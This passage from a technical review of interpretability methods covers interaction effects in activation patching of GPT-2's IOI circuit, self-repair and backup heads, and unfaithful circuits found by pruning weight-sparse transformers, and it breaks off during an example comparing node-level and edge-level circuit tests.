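The IOI circuit is a useful test case because the researchers who discovered it had already worked out what its heads do, partly by removing whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows some of their results, in units of logit difference.

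| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
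| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly all of its effect. Head 9.6 is one of the three name movers, but corrupting it improves the model's performance on average, so noising ranks it third from last, among the heads that harm the task. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from PIE ranks 4–12 to NIE ranks 15–128.

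Ranking by PIE instead loses a different part of the circuit. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them, head 5.5, is in the top 26 by PIE. These heads pass on information about the repeated name, which the model can't use when the rest of it is processing three unrelated names. Like the inputs to an AND gate, they have an effect only when the rest of the circuit is working. A researcher who kept only the top 26 heads by either measure would miss known members of the circuit, and nothing in the ranking would show that they were missing.

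These are also averages over very different prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the average.

### Patching several components adds more terms

Scores for single components become still less informative when a researcher uses them to choose a set of components and then patches the set. Write $Y(\{A\})$ for the output on the clean prompt with A corrupted, and $Y(\emptyset)$ for the output with nothing corrupted. The *cross-interaction* of two components is

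$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A, B\}) - Y(\emptyset).$$

It measures how much the effect of corrupting A grows when B is already corrupted. The OR gives 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = 1, because corrupting one input changes the output only if the other is already corrupted. The AND gives 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, because once one input is corrupted, corrupting the other has no further effect. These signs are opposite to INT's, which compares A's effect when everything else is clean with its effect when everything else is corrupted.

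For a larger set $C$, the effect of corrupting all of it is

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T),$$

with one extra term for every pair, every group of three, and so on. Single-head tests measure none of these terms.

Heads outside a circuit can have a large combined effect. Corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Corrupting all the heads also had the smaller effect in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so a few odd prompts do not explain the result. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Whether those heads are useful therefore depends on whether the circuit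 is intact. A search for heads to ablate could even pick a set whose effects cancel.

MLP blocks interact too. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues published the circuit for completing a range of years and described its early MLP blocks mostly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, removing one block would make the others matter less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing block 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing block 2 lowers it by 0.517, but removing both lowers it by 1.107, 0.216 more than the sum. The two blocks partly do the same job, so scoring them separately understates their combined effect.

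### Redundant causes

The OR case is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of ablation to David Lewis's counterfactual theory, in which an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. They call it *preemption* if Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later.

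Mueller treats backup heads as preemption, which he considers the easier case to investigate because researchers can remove the components they have already found and see which others start to matter. This method works only if the first component has some visible effect on its own. If two components are perfectly redundant, removing either one alone has no visible effect, so researchers have no reason to start with either.

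Mueller also answers the objection that missing a few components does little harm. He replies that some kinds of computation may be more redundant than others, in which case single-component tests will keep missing the same kinds. But as of 2024 he knew of no confirmed case of full overdetermination in a large language model, and he noted that several causes of one effect usually add up, which leaves each of them detectable. This is true of the two MLP blocks, which overlap but each have a clear effect alone.

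*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) finds a similar mixture among attention heads when it separates redundancy from synergy in a ten-head version of the IOI circuit. Duplicate-token and induction heads were the most redundant pairing, and induction and S-inhibition heads were the most synergistic. Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 showed almost no effect when patched alone but mattered in pairs. However, head 4.11 ranks seventh by NIE in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, so whether a head looks unimportant when tested alone depends on the circuit and the ablation used.

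### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, later components appear to make up for one that a researcher has removed. The backup name movers were an early example, and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that self-repair extends well beyond that circuit. The paper studied how Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, completes 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played.

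One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers run on the changed activations. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

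Ablating one layer can understate its importance because later layers compensate. McGrath and colleagues found two forms of compensation by comparing each layer's output before and after an ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributes 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only 0.6.

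The two mechanisms are easy to confuse because ablating a component can have no effect on the output under either one. Suppose a component contributes $x$, and the output is the sum of its contribution and a later component's. If the later component cancels whatever the first contributes, the output is 0 whether or not we ablate the first. If the later component normally adds nothing but supplies $x$ when the first is missing, the output is always $x$.

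Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned it from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla also self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes damage components by accident, which would reward robustness much as dropout does.

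### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that the later component switches on when the earlier one is ablated. On their account, the later component always opposes the earlier one, and ablation only removes what was holding it back.

To test this they varied how much of a signal they removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They then set those neurons to a range of values, which they call doses. A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If a later component were a backup waiting for a failure, its contribution should stay level and then jump. A counterweight's contribution should change steadily:

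$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose, $\gamma$ is a fixed coupling and "own" is what the component contributes regardless of the signal. Of the 81 later neurons and directions they examined, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, with negative $\gamma$. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at two doses in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

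A permanent coupling can look like a dormant backup. If "own" is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5 in the equation, the contribution is 0 at the normal dose, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 at full reversal. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would report that an inactive component had become active.

The same analysis suggests that the choice of ablation matters more. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the signal past its value on the false statement instead of removing it, and some of the "repair" that follows is a response to this reversal.

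The steady response is good evidence against a sudden switch on this task, though other smooth curves would fit the same points. The proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They also tried the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

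Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition of this kind in models with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's output, especially in the first two-thirds of the network. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be complete reversal, 0 no relation). Ablating a layer in such a model also removes what the next layer was correcting, so the total effect will understate what the ablated layer wrote. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backups in GPT-2's IOI circuit.

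Those backups respond differently when the name movers are removed. If a head is a backup, its effect should grow. For three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10), Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a change of at most 0.02. The effect of the fourth, 10.6, grew by 0.10. The largest changes came from heads that behave less like name movers: the effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 went from harming the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads by how much each contributed directly after the name movers were removed, so a head with a small but steady contribution could qualify.

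Not every circuit has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things, then repeating the search that had found it on what remained. In all four models, the second search found almost nothing. It probably would have found a compact spare circuit, but it could have missed a backup spread thinly over many edges.

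### Testing in both directions

The remedy that takes the least compute is to noise and denoise every component and keep those that score highly on either test. This doubles the number of runs, but it finds both inputs of the OR and the AND and gives INT for each component. Where no matching corrupted prompt exists, Mueller suggests ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not.

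Both tests miss some mechanisms. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. All three inputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting one input in the clean run leaves two at 1, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one input in the corrupted run leaves the other two at 0, so the output stays at 0. NIE, PIE and INT are therefore zero for each input, although the three together determine the output. Patching changes the output only when it is applied to at least two inputs at once.

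A nonzero INT also does not show which other components are involved. Removing the name movers barely affects heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, even though all three have the negative INT expected of backups for the name movers.

### Removing a group first

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once with a chosen group of heads intact and once with that group removed. They rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the OR example, ablating B has an effect of 0 while A is intact and 1 once A is removed. They prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on every single-component measure taken in the intact model, including activation and gradient. The growth score also captures all the interactions between a head and the removed group at once, without testing each one separately.

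Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit, where removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation (chance is 50%). When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was not just picking out heads that respond to any disruption. The eight top-ranked heads also mattered causally. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held these eight heads at their normal outputs to keep them from compensating, the logit difference fell by a further 0.90.

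This success is hard to reconcile with the three backup heads that did not respond, but the two studies used different measures. Gong and colleagues scored changes across the model's whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked only at the two names. A head could change a lot on one measure and hardly at all on the other.

The larger limitation is that a researcher must already know which group to remove. The ranking was also much less accurate outside the IOI backups. It agreed with a separate measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

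### Sorting edges into gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, find one circuit by noising and another of about the same size by denoising, then classify edges by comparing the two. They label edges found only by noising as parts of AND gates, edges found only by denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges found by both as "adders", whose contributions sum. On the IOI task, removing one edge of a supposed AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, and removing one edge of a supposed OR gate did very little, as expected if the labels are correct.

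Most existing search methods use only noising. According to Chen and colleagues, methods that ablate edges one after another usually keep only part of each OR gate, and the order of the search determines which part. Faster methods that estimate effects from gradients miss OR gates entirely. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, combining noising with denoising produced circuits that were about as faithful as before. Removing these circuits damaged the model more, which suggests that they omitted fewer backup routes. Repeated searches also found more similar circuits.

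The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, and the AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, which makes the labels more believable. But the labels depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include adders that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will look like AND gates. Some relationships also have no label. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is active, both noising and denoising change it, so the edges would look like adders even though their effects are not additive.

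### Treating interactions as findings

Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting interactions as results rather than trying to eliminate them. They compare this with epidemiology, where researchers study interactions for their own sake. One study of stomach infections found that the association between alcohol and infection had opposite signs in younger and older adults, which averaging over both groups would have hidden.

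In the IOI circuit, the sign of INT differs with a head's role. Name movers have negative INT, and the heads that pass on information about the repeated name have positive INT. All 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition heads depend on the outputs of the other heads.

The results were easier to interpret because the roles of these heads were already known. Negative name movers also have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads are positive, so grouping heads by INT alone would have put two quite different kinds together. In a model where functions are spread more diffusely, each value might mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that combinations still need to be tested, though measuring interactions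 can help researchers choose which ones to try first.

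## Can a small set of nodes reproduce a behaviour by a route the model does not use?

Scoring nodes one at a time misses those that matter only as a group. An optimiser can account for these interactions by comparing whole sets of nodes and keeping the smallest one that still performs the task. But a network with thousands of nodes has an enormous number of subsets, and some of them may give the right answer in a way the intact network never does.

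### How pruning learns a mask

Pruning, in this sense, attaches a number $\tau_i$ to every node. If the number is positive the node runs normally, and otherwise the method ablates it, usually by mean ablation. Together these on/off settings form a mask. Gradient descent leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

$$L(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, k(\tau).$$

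Here $p_\tau(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the masked model gives to the correct answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $k$ is the number of nodes kept, and $\lambda$ is the price of keeping one. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, removing a hundred nodes is worthwhile whenever it raises the task loss by less than 0.01. (An on/off switch has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so researchers substitute the slope of a smooth curve.)

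This objective doesn't depend on how the full model reaches its answer, or even on what that answer is. If one mask preserves the model's procedure and another uses a shortcut through the same weights, and both have the same loss, the one with fewer nodes scores better. The objective also rewards a circuit for getting a prompt right when the model gets it wrong.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

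Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used this kind of pruning in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, on language models designed to be easier to interpret. They forced most weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. A node may be one neuron, one channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single read from or write to the residual stream.

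Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models of similar overall ability.

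The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues checked that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. When they ablated only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell severely. This shows that the model depends on those nodes, but a node could have a different function in the model than in the circuit.

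More convincing evidence comes from a circuit for closing lists, where the model chooses between one closing bracket and two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head uses a high average to identify a nested list. If two brackets are open, the average is 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with just one bracket. The unpruned model did make this error on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A good task score alone would have given no particular reason to expect the circuit to predict the intact network's behaviour correctly.

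Even so, Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that doing so makes no difference. They found it much harder to get circuits that work when the nodes outside the circuit take any normal value than circuits that work when those nodes are fixed at their mean. They defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a network into an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are. That argument is reasonable for an arbitrary ablation, but an optimiser searches through a vast number of ablations and keeps the rare ones that help.

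### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of the three tasks, and two of the sparse models did on the third, which was telling questions from statements. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori switched from mean to zero ablation early on because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits.

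One task was to complete prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". Drori then changed the required answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, so "when rita went to the woods," had to be completed with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes learned this nonsense task to a loss below 0.05, giving the required word a probability of about 95%. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to favour "when" over every other word, not just over "is".

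The real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss, so a circuit's size is somewhat informative. But researchers rarely have a nonsense version of the task for comparison, and without one a 30-node circuit would look like a success. With mean ablation, even the real pronoun task took about 100 nodes.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, ran a similar null control on vision transformers, which classify images. A circuit had to give the output for one class when shown pictures of an unrelated class. For example, it might have to answer "zebra" when shown a pizza. Circuits with 19% of the model's nodes gave the required answer on 92.9% of new images. When Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy stayed at 52.5%, close to chance.

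So the mask could not memorise labels, but it could connect a distinction the model represents to an output the model never uses it for. The nonsense pronoun task has the same form, since the model does track whether a name is male or female. A successful pruning run may therefore be decent evidence that a network contains some information, but it is poor evidence of how the network uses it.

Even the first inference can fail if the search is powerful enough. Drori cites earlier work in which masks performed well on vision tasks in networks with random weights, and Wen and colleagues prove a related result about pruning random transformers. A commenter on Drori's post objected that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, yet a screw's shape is still evidence of its purpose. The objection is fair, but the more pieces someone searches,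 the more likely it is that the screw they find got its shape by chance.

### Nodes that change their job

Drori also compared what individual nodes do before and after pruning. The circuit for the pronoun task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head puts a lot of attention on the name at the last token of a prompt. In the circuit, its attention is uniform, because pruning removed all the query and key nodes that determine which tokens the head attends to.

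The circuit still works because the only value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose a prompt has six tokens and the value is 6 at the name and 0 elsewhere. Attending only to the name gives 6, and attending equally to all tokens gives 1, which is weaker but still depends only on the name. The full model's head has other value nodes, so uniform attention would also mix in their values from every other token. According to Drori, the original model could not use the circuit's mechanism, and the circuit misses a crucial part of what that model does.

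Some nodes also have different activations in the circuit and in the model:

| Node | In the pruned circuit | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 (pronoun for the first of two names) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, node 244 (same task) | At the last token, its sign shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, it does not depend on the first name |
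| Layer 1 MLP output, node 1455 (questions or statements) | Negative on questions, roughly zero otherwise | At the last token, it does not distinguish questions from statements |

The first change may be fairly harmless, because in both cases the node's activation is higher on male names than on female ones. The other two are more serious. In the circuit, node 244 reads the first name's gender and raises or lowers the matching pronoun, but in the model it can't do this because its activation lacks the relevant information. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the circuit would fit the circuit perfectly but describe the model wrongly.

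### The right answers by the wrong rule

In the pronoun task with two names, a typical prompt is "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the models using only prompts where the two names had opposite genders, so two rules gave the same answers:

- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that is the opposite gender to the second name.

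The rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model was right 89% of the time on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender ones, so it cannot have relied mainly on the second rule.

Drori pruned this model 100 times, varying the starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of the 77 gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means that in those cases pruning had found only the wrong rule. Others generalised much better. All 77 came from the same model, task and settings, and a researcher could not have told from their scores on the pruning data which ones to distrust.

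A related problem was already known from other ways of simplifying a model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on a Dyck language with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. They then simplified the second layer's attention, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most over a sample of training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model's predictions nearly matched the original's on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns the two models' predictions differed considerably, although the original remained almost perfect.

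The error can also go the other way. When Friedman and colleagues made the attention head look only at its highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have overestimated the original. They found similar gaps between simplified and original models when models trained on Java had to complete code in other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction. They suggest that the gaps are larger on more "algorithmic" predictions, where the model has to use one particular feature precisely, and smaller where many local clues point to the same answer.

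None of these simplifications involved a search for low task loss, so a simplified model can differ from the original even without an optimiser exploiting the test. Pruning does involve such a search, which could exploit the test. In both cases, testing both models on inputs outside the original sample can expose the difference, provided the candidate rules give different outputs on those inputs.

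### How normalisation magnifies a weak signal

A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before computing the logits. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the first favouring the right answer and the second holding everything else. In the full model, 40 nodes each write 0.1 to the first coordinate, and other nodes write a total of 3 to the second, which gives (4, 3). This vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). If the logit difference is ten times the rescaled first coordinate, it is 8.

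If we keep only 4 of the 40 nodes and zero-ablate the rest, the stream is (0.4, 0). Its length is 0.4, so normalisation turns it into (1, 0) and the logit difference is 10. The circuit has a tenth of the original signal but scores higher than the full model. If we had divided by the full model's length of 5 instead, the first coordinate would have been 0.08 and the logit difference 0.8.

Drori found that the stream entering the final normalisation was indeed smaller in the pruned models. Gao and colleagues' procedure can strengthen a weak signal in a second way. Their pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits after pruning, and they write that it is unclear whether this is principled.

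One remedy is to freeze the normalisation by running the full model on each input, recording the number it divides by, and using that number in the circuit. When Drori did this during pruning, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach a given loss, as we would expect if the earlier circuits had relied on the magnification.

However, freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. In the larger of two models, circuits pruned with frozen normalisation did better on same-gender prompts, but in the smaller model they did worse. Drori found this surprising and warns that it may partly reflect the pruning settings, which Drori tuned once per model and reused for all 100 runs.

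In vision transformers, Zhang found that freezing the normalisation of circuits learned without freezing lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model. Freezing it throughout the search can make the calculation break down, because replacing nodes with their means can make the residual stream much larger than in the full model, and dividing by the full model's smaller normalisation factor then lets the values grow. In these runs, nine circuits ended up with no nodes.

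Zhang's solution was to divide by the larger of the full model's number and the circuit's. In the example above, a circuit with a stream of length 0.4 would still divide by 5, but one with a stream of length 20 would divide by 20. This prevents magnification without causing the breakdown, although the circuit now depends on information from the full model and cannot run alone. Zhang also changed the target of the search from the correct label to the model's decision, so a circuit no longer scores better by correcting the model's mistakes.

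Circuits found with these changes passed a separate test. Zhang compressed the vision model by removing 70% of its weights, which made it worse at recognising some classes. For each class, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Restoring weights inside the class's own circuit repaired 93% of the total damage, while restoring the same number from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes repaired at most 42%. The circuits therefore contain weights that the intact model depends on for those classes, though the test does not show that anyone has correctly described what those weights do.

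### Ablations that cancel

In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who had seen similar results in other models described a second mechanism. A search that can ablate many nodes at once can ablate nodes that are important individually but whose effects cancel. Suppose the circuit keeps a node that adds 1 to the logit difference and leaves out node P, which adds 5, and node N, which subtracts 5.

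| Outside nodes ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 |
| Both P and N | 1 |
| P only | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| N only | 1 + 5 = 6 |

Ablating P alone reverses the answer, but an ordinary faithfulness test would suggest that P and N are irrelevant because the circuit matches the full model exactly.

Cancellation can also help a circuit perform a task that the model does not. Suppose that after female names, P raises the logit of "when" by 5 and N lowers it by 5. These effects cancel in the full model, but if pruning keeps P and removes N, the circuit will predict "when" after female names, as the nonsense task requires.

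### Random and adversarial ablation

The same commenter proposed testing many combinations of the outside nodes instead of ablating them all at once. If these nodes are irrelevant, the output should stay the same whichever of them are ablated. This requirement is much stricter because it has to hold for every combination. The commenter adds that it makes freezing the normalisation unnecessary, presumably because the circuit can no longer depend on a nearly empty residual stream.

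Nobody can test every combination, so one option is to sample them at random. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does this with a method that breaks up a network's weights instead of its activations. It multiplies each part it classifies as unnecessary by a random number between 0 and 1, and penalises any change in the output. In the example with P and N, random multipliers would make the logit difference negative about 32% of the time, so the test would quickly expose the problem.

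Random sampling works much less well when the cancelling effects are spread over many nodes. Suppose 100 pairs of nodes replace P and N, with one node in each pair adding 0.05 and the other subtracting 0.05. The total on each side is still 5, but with random multipliers the deviations mostly average out, and the logit difference stays within about 0.2 of 1 in most samples. Ablating all the positive nodes and none of the negative ones would still lower it to −4. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, but an optimiser set to maximise the damage would find it easily.

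Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) used such an adversary in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into thousands of simple parts and treated these as nodes. On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the nodes responsible in two ways. One search fully ablated every node outside the candidate set, as ordinary pruning does, and found 6 nodes. The other also included random and adversarial ablations, and found 150. The table shows the probability of "her" when they tested each set in three ways.

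| Nodes kept | All outside nodes ablated | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six nodes seem to explain the prediction completely under the ordinary test. They give it a much higher probability than the full model does, as if the rest of the model were interfering. They also pass the test with random ablations. Only the adversarial test shows that nodes outside the circuit can overturn the prediction.

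The search did not find these six nodes by chance, though. They form two short pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb "lost" by predicting a pronoun. Nearly the same nodes have the strongest effects in the larger circuit. The small circuit mainly leaves out the suppression of other continuations. There is therefore good evidence that these pathways help to produce "her", but the rest of the model matters here too.

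According to a post announcing the work, this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, since they use full or random ablations with no adversary. The reasoning applies widely, but the detailed evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model with 67 million parameters. How badly other methods fail probably depends on how many nodes they can search over and how directly they optimise task loss.

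An adversary can also be so strong that it makes a correct circuit fail. Suppose that the circuit gives a logit difference of 3, and that 10,000 irrelevant nodes each add or subtract 0.001 at random. Their total effect is normally tiny. But an adversary that can choose different nodes for every prompt will ablate only the positive ones, leaving about 5,000 negative ones with a combined effect of −5, which outweighs the circuit's 3.

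The commenter's group therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts. The adversary can then no longer pick the nodes that happen to be negative on each prompt, and a fixed set of 5,000 nodes would typically shift any one result by only about 0.07. It can still use an ablation that exploits real structure, such as the cancelling pairs, because that does the same damage on every prompt.

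This restriction does not settle how much damage a faithful circuit should withstand. Even the 150-node circuit that Braun and colleagues found with an adversary scores only 0.443 under adversarial ablation, compared with the model's 0.586, and they accept that it does not quite capture all the relevant computation. Their decomposition of the whole model is more fragile. The KL divergence of its output distribution from the original (0 means no change) was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, so choosing the number of steps means judging when further steps stop revealing missing mechanisms and start exploiting noise.

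### Does the problem lie in pruning or in sparse training?

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning algorithm, which the experiments show can find small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model. They provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea, because a better algorithm might find faithful circuits in the same models. Drori suggests first finding a good measure of faithfulness, then changing the algorithm to optimise for it, and then checking whether circuits in sparse models are still smaller than those in dense ones.

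Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which also affects how far these results apply to their circuits. Drori thinks in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits than zero ablation. But mean ablation does not remove the problem, because Zhang used it and could still deliberately find circuits that answered with the wrong class.

Sparse training also differs from removing weights after training. Zhang compared circuits that matched their models equally well, and found that removing up to 90% of a trained vision transformer's weights did not reduce the number of nodes in its circuits. Zhang hypothesises that a network can organise its computation around sparsity if sparsity is present during training, whereas later removal only takes weights out of a computation already organised in some other way. If so, Gao and colleagues may be right that their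 models are simpler inside, even if the pruned circuits make them look simpler than they are.

One way to check for this is to avoid pruning for a particular task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses an automated procedure built on a language model to test whether people can understand individual weights across the full training distribution. An explanation that fits a weight on one narrow task but not elsewhere would fail this test, whereas task-specific pruning would never detect the mismatch.

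## Does testing nodes instead of edges change the verdict on a circuit?

Researchers often describe a circuit as a set of edges but test it by ablating whole nodes. A node that stays in the circuit still sends its output to every later node, including those the circuit does not connect it to. The test therefore scores a larger circuit than the published one, and the score can be much higher or much lower than the published circuit would get if its edges were tested instead.

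### What a node test leaves running

Suppose a network has four nodes in a row, A, B, C and D, where D is the output. Each node receives input from every earlier one, so there are six edges: A → B, A → C, A → D, B → C, B → D and C → D. A researcher claims that the circuit is the chain A → B → C → D, which uses three of these edges. A node test ablates every node outside the circuit. All four nodes are in this circuit, so the test ablates nothing and the circuit matches the model perfectly, whatever the other three edges do.

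An edge test decides separately what each node receives along each edge. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Here $z'_u$ is $u$'s output on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run, which may differ from its clean output if some of its own inputs are corrupted.

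Suppose A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, B copies A, C copies B, and D computes the logit difference.

| What D computes | Full model | Node test | Edge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C + 2A | 3 | 3 (100%) | 1 (33%) |
| 5C − 2A | 3 | 3 (100%) | 5 (167%) |

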